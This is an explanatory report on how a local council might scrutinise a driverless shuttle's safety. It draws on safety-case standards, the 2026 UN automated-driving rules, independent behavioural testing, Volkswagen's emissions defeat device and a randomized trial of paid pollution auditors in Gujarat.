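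A regulator could reduce both problems by investigating some ordinary weeks as well as disasters. It could choose a few companies at random, read their incident logs and internal warnings, and record how managers responded before anyone knew whether harm would follow. The council can do a small version of this by asking the shuttle company for its five most serious incidents of the past six years, including near misses. For each one, it could request the first internal message, what the company told outsiders, and what it repaired. If the company replies that it had no such incidents in 263,000 hours of driving, the council should ask how the company looked for them.

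## Safety cases and the outsiders who review them

The shuttle company's past incidents may show how its managers behave, but not whether the new vehicle can handle snow, trams and a school. The company would write a safety case to argue that the vehicle can. Under the York guidance from Hawkins and colleagues, the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

A real safety case can run to hundreds of pages. A very small one for the shuttle might start with the claim that the vehicle is safe enough to carry passengers on the new route, and support it with four narrower claims:

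| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers have found the route's serious hazards | Workshops with tram drivers, teachers and firefighters; the old shuttle's logs | The route stays the same |
| At 20 miles an hour, the shuttle stops before hitting a child who steps out 15 metres ahead | 500 test-track runs with a child-sized dummy, without a collision | The track resembles the road |
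| The shuttle stops somewhere safe if the weather exceeds its limits | Simulations and supervised drives in snow | The sensors can tell when the snow is too heavy |
| The company will find and repair new faults after launch | Fault logs and an audit of its safety management system | Staff keep reporting faults |

Suppose a reviewer learns that the company ran all 500 tests on dry tarmac. The shuttle takes half a second to react and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. At 20 miles an hour, it travels 4.5 metres before braking and 8 metres while braking, for a total of 12.5 metres. On packed snow, it might slow by only 2 metres per second every second. It would then need about 24 metres to stop and would hit the child at about 14 miles an hour.

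Engineers call such an objection a defeater. The test results are still correct, but they no longer support the claim, and another 5,000 runs on dry roads would not help. The company could limit the shuttle to 15 miles an hour in snow, which would cut the stopping distance to 14.6 metres but leave very little margin. It would also need evidence for a new claim, that either the shuttle or a member of staff will notice when the road is slippery.

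The dry-road claim has a weakness too. By the 3/p rule, 500 collision-free runs give 95% confidence only that the shuttle would hit the child in fewer than 0.6% of such encounters. A reviewer can raise these objections because the company has written down each step. The representative's statement that nobody has died in six years gives a reviewer much less to examine.

### UL 4600 and the York guidance

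UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous vehicles, first appeared in 2020. It requires the developer to make its own argument for safety, and sets no minimum number of test miles or pass mark for detecting pedestrians. The developer must work through long lists of hazards, design faults and common mistakes in reasoning, and justify leaving out any required item. Engineers who have only worked in a dry city can use these lists to find hazards they haven't encountered, such as heavy rain.

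Under UL 4600, the developer must also choose measurements that would reveal a false claim after launch. The shuttle company might record how far away each pedestrian was when the software first detected them. If the software often detected children too late for the shuttle to stop, the claim about the school would be false even if no child had been hurt. An independent assessor must review the case, but the assessor can work for the developer if the developer protects their independence. This arrangement does not meet the strict definition of independent assurance.

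UL 4600 focuses on what a finished safety case must cover, whereas the York guidance explains how to build one while developing the vehicle. Its eight stages run from describing the operating context and finding hazardous scenarios, through safety requirements and design, to verification. Each stage ends with part of the safety argument, which engineers adapt from a template. Most of the changes in version 1.1, issued in July 2026, concern verification.

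Hawkins and colleagues divide the main claim in two. The developer must argue that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains safe outside it. For the shuttle, the second part would include showing that it can recognise when the snow has become too heavy and that it has a plan for what to do next. Stopping may be the wrong plan if the shuttle is on the tram tracks.

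The York templates also mark the places where a reader needs separate reasons for confidence, such as the list of hazards. A developer might prove that it has dealt with every hazard on its list, but this means little if the list omits a hazard such as trams. The developer therefore has to argue that the list itself is good enough.

Hawkins and colleagues assume in their guidance that somebody has already decided what "sufficiently safe" means. They also consider only one autonomous system at a time, so they don't address problems that several systems could cause together, such as twelve shuttles blocking a street after each makes a sensible decision to stop.

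### How a reviewer checks the case

Developers have put more effort into writing safety cases than anyone has put into methods for checking them, according to *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026), a paper published by the engineering society SAE. Wagner proposes a three-stage method that includes separate checks of the argument and the evidence. To check the argument, the reviewer traces it to safety cases that other experts have reviewed, such as the Open Autonomy Safety Case.

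For the shuttle, the reviewer might notice that the reference case includes a claim about braking on slippery roads and the company's case does not. Comparing the two cases is a quick way to find omissions. It works less well for hazards that are also missing from the reference case, so the reviewer still has to think about the shuttle's particular route.

The reviewer should ask different questions about the evidence: which software version the company tested, who chose the scenarios, whether anyone discarded failed runs, and how closely the dummy resembled a child in a winter coat. If the engineers adjusted the software until it passed those 500 runs, the results are weak evidence of how it would respond to a child who steps out at a different angle.

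Wagner applied the method to several developers' safety cases while the developers were still working on them. Early review makes gaps easier to fix, but a reviewer who has suggested improvements for a year may find it hard to reject the finished case. Wagner also has a commercial interest as a co-founder of Edge Case, an American company that assesses autonomous vehicles and developed the Open Autonomy Safety Case. A council that wanted a fresh opinion could ask someone who had not helped with earlier drafts.

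The reviewer also has to examine the safety management system, because the claim about repairing faults after launch depends on it. Under draft guidance for the new UN rules, as summarised by the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, an authority should check that a company's safety policy covers its safety principles, the risks of its work, its organisational structure, evidence of its commitment to safety, and ways to involve staff. A company could satisfy much of this with a well-written document, so a better test is to pick three faults from the log and follow each from first report to repair.

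### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two texts on automated driving that share a technical foundation but differ in legal force. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement that the EU, Japan and South Korea apply. It binds the countries that apply the regulation, and they recognise each other's approvals. The companion global technical regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country can choose to turn into law (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

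Both texts depend heavily on the safety case. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. The regulation covers cars, buses and lorries, so it would apply to the shuttle.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global text from January, sets out the main duties. If a country applied them to the shuttle company, it would have to:

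- run a safety management system from development to the end of the vehicle's service, with periodic independent audits from inside and outside the company;
- describe the roads, speeds, weather, lighting and traffic in which the shuttle is meant to work;
- test it in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the simulation is credible;
- submit a safety case that the remaining risk is not unreasonable;
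- monitor the shuttles after launch, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities.

The shuttle would also need a tamper-resistant data recorder so that investigators could check the company's account of a crash against a record its staff could not easily alter.

The performance requirements are broad. One provision that Sidley quotes reads "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS means automated driving system. Another requires the system to try to reduce the severity of a collision it can't avoid. Uber's test car in Tempe would have failed that requirement, because its software braked hard only if it could prevent the crash altogether. Neither provision includes a number, so a lot depends on the assessor's judgement.

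Under the UN regulation, the authority that grants approval is the assessor, and it can use a designated technical service for some of the work. Under the global template, each country designates the assessor. Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. A proposal for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let assessors base their own test scenarios on the claims in the safety case, including scenarios at or beyond the edge of the operational design domain. An assessor could therefore test the shuttle's braking on snow even if the company had not. If the vehicle helped cause a collision during testing, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the cause.

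GlobalAutoRegs describes draft guidance that lets manufacturers explain how they apply the standard of a competent and careful human driver, without presuming that any method is better than another. The choice of method could matter a lot, since Waymo's San Francisco benchmark was more than five times the insurance institute's. The assessor should agree on the method with the company before seeing the results.

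In May 2026, the group that drafted the rules listed remote assistance among the subjects that the original versions did not address, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The British delegation also proposed guidance that would let a manufacturer meet its duty to respond to police and other officials by allowing them to drive the vehicle. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, has objected to relying on emergency crews in this way, saying that they do not bring "extra people to drive the vehicle off", according to Claims Journal.

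UN Regulation No. 185 will probably take effect at the end of January 2027, when the six-month objection period ends. That period began with the formal notice that the United Nations issued on 30 July 2026. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gives January 2027, though UN News expected the regulation to enter into force within about a month of the vote. More than one-fifth of the countries would have to object to stop it. A country can also accept the regulation but postpone applying it.

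Some approvals will come from a country other than the one where the vehicle drives. Switzerland's representative asked whether the competence requirements for authorities apply to those that receive another country's approval, and the British representative answered that they apply only to those that grant one. That makes sense because the receiving authority does not carry out the assessment, but it means that a council might depend on the skill of foreign officials it has never met. The drafting group has listed mutual recognition as a subject to review.

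Countries will add their own rules. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects Britain to use the UN requirements within its separate authorisation scheme. China published a mandatory national standard on 30 July 2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the UN rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but calls them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology". The guidance on applying the rules was still a draft when the forum voted, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) shows further revisions planned for September.

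### Self-certification and Tesla's Cybercab

The United States supported the UN rules, but Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy them into its own regulations. Federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with an assessor's judgement of a long argument. In January, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked the public about possible conflicts with American standards. A country that cannot adopt the global text must notify the UN forum and give the reason.

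American manufacturers instead certify their own vehicles. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified them as meeting every applicable federal standard. The same day, the agency opened an audit query, a review of the process and technical data behind that certification. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000.

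The phrase "that applied" may be the most important part of Tesla's statement. NHTSA will consider how far the certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards did not apply to the Cybercab. Such a decision can be reasonable, because a rule about the position of a brake pedal makes little sense for a car that no human can drive. NHTSA has studied how 81 federal standards apply to unusual designs, according to its *Notice and Request for Comment*. But under self-certification, the manufacturer decides first and can start carrying passengers before the agency has reviewed the decision.

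The query does not imply that Tesla broke any rule. It also isn't about how well the Cybercab drives, and the standards now in force hardly cover that. A 2024 standard on automatic emergency braking includes tests with a child-sized dummy, but the final rule gave manufacturers until September 2029 to comply.

NHTSA's planned tests of driving behaviour would go further. Morrison told Bloomberg, in an article carried by Claims Journal, that the tests are meant to let a manufacturer "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements. In June the agency proposed dropping the requirement for manual brake pedals in driverless vehicles, which would help Tesla deploy the Cybercab.

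Fixed tests have advantages over a safety case. Any competent laboratory can repeat them, and a company cannot pass them just by writing a persuasive document. However, a company can tune its software to a published test, and the regulator can only test behaviour that somebody thought of. Software updates can also make results out of date. For example, Waymo's vehicles might have passed a school-bus test before the August 2025 update and failed it afterwards. A regulator would do best to require both, with fixed tests for well-understood hazards and a safety case for the rest.

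### What TÜV SÜD examined at Waymo and Mobileye

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has reviewed two developers of driverless technology. In November 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme and remote assistance. In March 2026, TÜV SÜD issued a formal recommendation for the safety management system of Mobileye, an Israeli developer of automated driving systems, according to S&P Global's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system*.

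| Audit | What TÜV SÜD examined | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's safety case programme | Policies and interviews about how staff write and manage safety cases | An industry group's best practice and ISO 15026-2 |
| Waymo's remote assistance | Training and operations, including a site visit of several days | The same industry group's best practice |
| Mobileye's safety management | The system for governing safety in driverless vehicles | The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles |

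None of these audits tested the safety of a vehicle. For the safety case programme, TÜV SÜD looked at how Waymo creates claims, finds evidence for them and manages the process. It also interviewed staff to help check whether they followed the written policies. ISO 15026-2 mainly concerns the structure and contents of a safety case. This kind of audit could confirm that Waymo requires evidence for every claim without establishing that its cars stop for school buses.

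Waymo says its programme followed all the guidance in the industry document and met the ISO requirements. Its announcement includes a favourable quotation from a TÜV SÜD director but no audit report, so readers cannot see what the auditors criticised or how many records they sampled. Waymo doesn't say who paid for the audit, but presumably it did, and Mobileye presumably paid for its own review. Economists have tested how being paid by the company under review affects auditors' honesty.

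Later events show the limits of a process audit, though they do not prove that the audits were wrong. Two months after the announcement, a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer, although Waymo states that its vehicles do not rely solely on what remote workers tell them. Claims Journal reports that by July 2026 Waymo had also recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended motorway driving because its cars had driven through construction zones at speed.

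The Mobileye review has a clearer legal use because its standard is a law rather than an industry document. Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, requires a certificate for the manufacturer's safety management system before it will consider an EU approval for a fully automated vehicle, according to its *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*. TÜV SÜD's recommendation should help Mobileye meet that requirement, but an authority would still have to assess the vehicle.

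If the shuttle company produces a certificate, the council should ask for the full report and the auditor's contract. The contract would show who paid, what the auditor was allowed to see and whether the company could block the report's publication. A certificate for the management system would support only the last claim in the small safety case, that the company will find and repair new faults.

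### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

The main criticism of safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Whoever writes a safety case has to argue that the system is safe, often after the company has spent years and a lot of money on it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, because they will then look harder for the conditions in which it could cause an accident.

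The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Leaked fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. An independent review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, published in 2009, found that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss.

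The Ministry of Defence and the Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the work largely as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job.

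The project's independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, did not prevent this. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ approved BAE Systems' work without properly checking it or reading the reports. As a separate company with relevant expertise, QinetiQ would have looked independent on paper, but it could not give an independent opinion of reports it had not read.

The council could make the same mistake with the shuttle. If everyone believes that six years without a death have already proved it safe, the company will write the safety case to confirm that belief, and the reviewer will skim the case. The Nimrod had a much longer record than the shuttle, and it flew with a serious design fault for decades.

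One bad safety case does not show that the method is worse than the alternatives. The Nimrod safety case was also written for an old aircraft already in service, so a serious finding would have been expensive and embarrassing. A company that starts its safety case during design can act on an objection more cheaply. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written with the people who operate the equipment. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong.

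Later researchers have tried to include doubt in the argument itself. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed eliminative argumentation, in which engineers list reasons why each claim might be false and then try to rule them out. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 is similar. The people writing the safety case record such reasons, called defeaters, and explain how they resolved them. The York guidance's separate arguments for confidence serve much the same purpose.

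These methods make it harder to ignore an objection that somebody has raised, but a team can still fill the list with easy ones. The shuttle's engineers might rule out a flat battery and never mention snow. The people who raise objections should therefore include outsiders with no stake in the launch, such as a tram driver, a teacher from the school and an engineer from a rival company.

Few experiments have measured how many flaws reviewers of safety cases find. The council could make a rough estimate with a technique that software testers have long used. Before the review, an engineer secretly plants 20 flaws in a copy of the safety case. If the reviewer finds 12 of them, along with 9 genuine flaws, the reviewer seems to be catching about 60%. That would mean about 15 genuine flaws in total, with 6 still undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because an engineer can plant only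 the kinds of flaw that somebody has already thought of.

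## Driving tests run by independent bodies

If the shuttle company tested its braking only on dry tarmac, a reviewer can object but then has to wait for the company to supply new results. An outside tester can wet the track and test the braking there. The company no longer chooses the scenarios or decides which runs count, and the tester doesn't have to follow the company's reasoning. But a test shows only what happened in the cases the tester ran, whereas a safety case can also give reasons why the shuttle should cope with others.

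Independent driving tests lose much of their benefit if the company being tested sets the conditions. Nevada officials gave one of Google's cars the first government driving test for a self-driving vehicle in May 2012. Harris reports in *How Google’s Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test* that Google chose the route and limited the road and weather conditions. The car passed even though Google's engineers had to take control twice in 22 kilometres. The route had no roundabouts. Google had called them "particularly challenging" but assured Nevada in writing that its cars could handle them safely.

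Car buyers may be more familiar with crash ratings, which measure how badly the people inside a vehicle would fare in a crash. In the test described in IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), a car hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour with one front corner, and engineers check how well the cabin protects a dummy. The rating doesn't cover whether the vehicle would avoid the crash, which behavioural tests measure, so a shuttle with a top crash rating could still hit a child.

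### Fourteen driving skills

In October 2026, researchers at the University of Michigan published a two-part proposal for independent behavioural tests. US government agencies partly funded the work. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method. *Part II* (2026) gives the results, mainly for Autoware Universe, a free driving program popular with researchers. Most of the testing took place in a simulation of Mcity, the university's test track.

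The first test resembles a human driving test and covers 14 skills, including responding to a car that cuts in. The cut-in cases vary the distance to the other car when it starts to change lanes and the difference in speed. The researchers used 11,701 recorded cut-ins to find which combinations occur in real traffic, then calculated how hard the tested vehicle would have to brake in each case. They left out cases that needed almost no braking or more than 7.06 metres per second squared, roughly the limit on a dry road. They sampled the hardest of the remaining cases most densely.

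The council would need a different sample for winter. On packed snow, where the shuttle slows by only about 2 metres per second every second, nearly all the medium and hard cases would be impossible.

Autoware ran each of the 783 cases three times, because the same software can react differently to the same situation. It failed a skill if it had a collision in any run, and failing one skill meant failing the whole test. It failed eight of the 14 skills.

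| Skill | Cases | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle drifting into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Another vehicle turning left across its path | 99 | 56% |
| Another vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Another vehicle turning right in front of it | 72 | 3% |
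| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% |
| The six skills it passed | 286 | 0% |

The percentages overstate how often Autoware would crash in such situations on the road, because the sample over-represents hard cases. The pass mark is also so strict that 7 collisions in 273 left turns count as a failure, just as 78 in 99 pedestrian crossings do.

A vehicle can also pass a test despite a near miss. At crosswalks, Autoware never hit the pedestrian, but in six of 150 runs it entered the crossing less than a second after the pedestrian had cleared its path. The researchers therefore also graded how cautiously it drove. They counted too much caution as a fault, because a vehicle that brakes harder than necessary may get hit from behind. Autoware overreacted to 81% of the cut-ins.

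### Whole trips in simulated traffic

In the second test, Autoware drove laps of the simulated track among other vehicles. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. At that rate, it would take a very long time to see a good driving system crash, so the researchers made dangerous moves by nearby vehicles more common and corrected for this afterwards.

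Suppose a driver runs a particular red light once in 100,000 crossings, and the simulation raises this to once in 100. Each crash that results should then count as only a thousandth of a crash. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If P is the probability of a lap in normal traffic and q is its probability in the altered traffic, then

crashes per lap ≈ (1/n) × the sum of P/q over all laps that ended in a crash,

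where n is the total number of laps. The correction works if the model of normal traffic is accurate and the altered traffic can still produce every kind of crash.

After about 3,500 laps, the estimate for Autoware was one crash every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. This shows that the test can expose a weak system, but it is not evidence about commercial robotaxis.

The laps also revealed faults the researchers had not been looking for. In one roundabout, Autoware changed its path to avoid a car that had edged in, then got stuck. Its developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. At a junction, it blocked traffic by stopping for a crossing car that had a red light, because its predictions did not account for traffic signals.

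The main limitation is that the researchers gave the software the exact position of every vehicle, so they tested its decisions but not its ability to detect anything. A shuttle could do well on the test and still miss a child in the snow. Supplying those positions also requires access to the software, which a company could refuse.

Liu and colleagues needed no such access to test a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the company's supervised driving software. They fitted the car with a positioning device and, on the real track, sent a dummy car and a dummy child into its path on robot platforms low enough to drive over. The Tesla avoided a collision in all ten tests, five with the dummy car turning left and five with the dummy child crossing the road.

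### How much a clean result proves

By the 3/p rule, n clean runs drawn at random give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The rule is inaccurate for very small n, and the exact limit for five clean runs is 45%. The Tesla's five clean runs are therefore consistent with a failure rate of 40% in such encounters. The Tesla probably did better than Autoware, which crashed in 56% and 79% of its runs in the same two situations, although the cases were not identical.

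Autoware's pass on cut-ins is based on 36 cases, each run three times. If all 108 runs were independent, they would put an upper bound of 2.7% on its failure rate for that mix of cases. If the repeats added no information, the bound would be 8%.

Liu and colleagues claim more than this, generating enough cases for "95% confidence" that a vehicle has the skill. They assume that a vehicle that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. In their cut-in example, they set to zero the chance that a vehicle fails a case close to one it passed. The roundabout fault they report is a reason to doubt this, because it appeared only when the two vehicles were in a very specific relative position, and a tester could have passed Autoware on several similar cases and missed it.

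The council could work out how many runs it needs from the risk it is willing to accept. Suppose 200 children a year step out in front of the shuttles on the new route, and the council wants 95% confidence that the shuttles will hit no more than one child in ten years. It must show that the failure rate is below one in 2,000, which takes about 6,000 runs without a hit. If resetting the dummy takes ten minutes, that is 1,000 hours on the track to test one skill in one kind of weather. Simulated runs are much cheaper, but the council would also need evidence that the simulator is realistic.

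### Combinations that no list contains

If a tester describes a scenario by ten features, such as the weather and the speed of the nearest car, and gives each feature five settings, there are about 9.8 million combinations. Running each for one minute would take more than 18 years. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that scenario-based testing has no sound rule for when to stop. Even a tester who has covered every item on a list doesn't know how much risk remains.

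Suppose the shuttle fails only when snow hides the road markings, a tram is alongside and the sun shines straight into a camera. It could pass a separate test for each condition. If each condition occurs independently in 1% of scenarios, all three occur together in one scenario in a million. A fleet that encounters 5,000 scenarios a day would meet that combination about every 200 days.

Zhao and colleagues propose measuring the probability of failure in a randomly chosen scenario, with each scenario weighted by how often it occurs. If the shuttle follows a tram in 10% of scenarios and fails in one of every 10,000 of these, that adds 10 failures per million scenarios. If a child steps out in one scenario in 10,000 and the shuttle fails 5% of the time, that adds 5. Failures involving the child matter more because the harm is worse, but a tester who tried only that scenario would miss most of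 the failures.

For the same reason, finding many faults doesn't necessarily make a vehicle much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of IBM software in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years. Fixing a hundred of these would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

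*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) recommends running more tests in demanding situations while keeping the cases within each situation representative of real traffic. This is sensible when the number of tests is limited, but it leaves a large margin of error in the estimated rate of rare events in easy conditions, such as a serious crash on an empty road.

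### Passing the test without being safe

Manufacturers design for the tests they expect. After IIHS began crashing cars on the front corner nearest the driver, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 models. The institute later took seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one performed well enough for a good rating. In the worst, the barrier reached as much as 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side. None of this broke any rule, and the institute had encouraged companies to fix the driver's side first. A developer could tune driving software to a published set of scenarios in the same way.

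American regulators measured exhaust emissions in a laboratory while a car followed a published pattern of speeds on rollers. In a statement of facts agreed with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that its engineers had designed software to recognise these tests. The car limited its emissions of nitrogen oxides to the legal level during a test, but sometimes emitted 35 times as much on the road. Volkswagen put such software in about 585,000 diesel cars sold in the United States from 2009 to 2015.

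In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues reconstructed the mechanism from the engine software. The program tracked the time and distance since the start of the drive and compared them with stored profiles of official tests. The main American test, for example, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. The program kept emissions low only while the drive matched at least one profile, because a car that had departed from all of them had to be on a real road. Later versions also checked whether the steering wheel had turned more than 20 degrees, since a car tested on rollers does not need to be steered.

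Regulators' standard tests could not reveal Volkswagen's deception, because the cars met emissions limits during those tests. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed it by measuring emissions on the road, where two of the three cars they tested emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen learned of the results around March 2014 and gave regulators false explanations for more than a year. In August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and revealed that the cars behaved differently under test.

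A driverless vehicle could detect a test more easily than a diesel engine can, because it has access to its location and might also detect a robot platform or unusually empty streets. Software trained on thousands of runs with the same dummy might respond better to that dummy than to real children, even if no one intended it.

### Random, secret and repeated tests

A week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2015) told manufacturers that it might test any vehicle under any conditions reasonably expected in normal use. An official quoted in Good Morning America's *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal* said manufacturers "don't need to know" what the new tests are. The agency warned that certification would take longer.

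Secret test cases are harder to practise for, but the secrecy also makes it difficult for a developer to challenge an unfair test. The shuttle company could reasonably complain if it failed a scenario that was physically impossible, and it could not repair a fault without learning how the fault arose. A tester could publish the types of situation and the rules for selecting cases, keep the actual cases secret until the verdict, and then release them and write new ones.

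Random sampling also prevents memorisation. Liu and colleagues varied the traffic on every lap for this reason. But the result of a random test depends partly on luck. A vehicle that fails 2% of cases has a 36% chance of passing all 50 cases in a random draw, so two companies with equally good vehicles could easily get different verdicts. Using the same random draw for every company in a round would be fairer, and a larger draw would make the verdict more reliable.

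Both methods assess only the version of the software tested, and an update like the one behind Waymo's school-bus violations can make the result out of date. Repeating everything after each update would be slow, since the simulated laps for Autoware took 936 hours, or 39 days. The shuttle company might have released another update by then, although using more computers would shorten the wait.

A short retest is cheaper but catches only large increases in the failure rate. After 300 random runs, a tester would have a 95% chance of noticing that an update had raised the failure rate to 1%. If the rate had risen from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the tester would miss the increase about three times in four. Short retests therefore suit minor updates, but major updates need the full test.

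The company should not decide which updates are minor. In 2014, Volkswagen released an update that it presented as an improvement to its cars. According to the Department of Justice statement, the update also used the steering-wheel check to help the software recognise tests. An outside tester could require the company to describe every change, and could fully retest a random selection of the supposedly minor updates.

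Contag and colleagues argue that black-box tests are nearly useless for finding a hidden test detector, so they searched the software instead. They found 406 potential defeat devices in 926 versions of engine software. Searching would be harder with driving software that has learned its behaviour from data, because it may contain no readable rule. A tester could instead compare the vehicle's performance on the track and on the street, as the West Virginia researchers did for emissions. If the shuttle detects the dummy child at 40 metres but usually detects real children of the same size at 25 metres in similar conditions, the test result is a poor guide to how it will perform outside the school.

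## Whether auditors report truthfully when the audited company pays

The shuttle company would probably choose and pay its outside tester, as Waymo and Mobileye presumably chose and paid TÜV SÜD. A tester who fails the shuttle may lose the client, and other companies may then prefer someone more lenient. Many testers would be honest anyway, but a council reading a favourable report can't tell whether its tester was one of them. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, economists have measured how much this arrangement distorts reports, because a second team could repeat the auditors' measurements.

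### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to file a yearly environmental audit. Under the original scheme, each plant hired an audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons. They measured pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney, then sent the results to the plant and the state regulator.

The scheme's written rules were strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000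 rupees. For 24,000 rupees, some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and her co-authors ran a two-year trial with the regulator at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the plants to leave the usual arrangement, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
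- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fund paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the most accurate half of the auditors, 40,000 to the next quarter and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

Near the end of the second year, the college staff also made surprise checks at plants that still hired their own auditors. The results imply these shares of readings above the legal limit:

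| Arrangement | According to the auditors | According to the rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 15.5% | 44.3% |
| Reformed | 33.1% | 38.5% |

Auditors whom the plants had chosen reported only about a third as many violations as the rechecks found. The reform cut the gap between the reported and rechecked violation rates from 28.8 percentage points to 5.4, or by 81%.

The false readings clustered just below the limit. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors under the usual arrangement reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The rechecks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Many auditors seem to have written down a number that would pass without looking too good. The council could look for the same pattern in a test report on the shuttle. If the vehicle stopped barely short of the dummy in nearly every run, the council should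 ask for the raw data.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network J-PAL, reports a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average reduction also depends on several very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings almost halves the estimate.

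The share of pollution readings within the limit hardly changed, because most of the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or disconnected utilities in under 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. A truthful report on the shuttle would probably change the company's behaviour only if the council were willing to act on it.

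### Which change made the difference

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Some weaker evidence comes from several audit firms that worked under both arrangements in the same year. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to be within the limit at the reformed plants. The reform therefore did not work merely by attracting more honest firms. Extra income alone can't explain the change either, since a firm would have had that income wherever it was working.

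When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. This suggests the bonus helped, provided nothing else changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that a recent recheck made auditors more accurate at plants that still paid them directly.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform reinforce one another. An auditor can take a higher fee and still invent readings if nobody rechecks them, and a reputation for leniency still attracts clients unless auditors are assigned at random. A council that adopted only one part, such as changing the auditor every three years, could not cite the trial as support. Gujarat already had that rule when its auditors were hiding most of the violations.

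### From chimneys to shuttles

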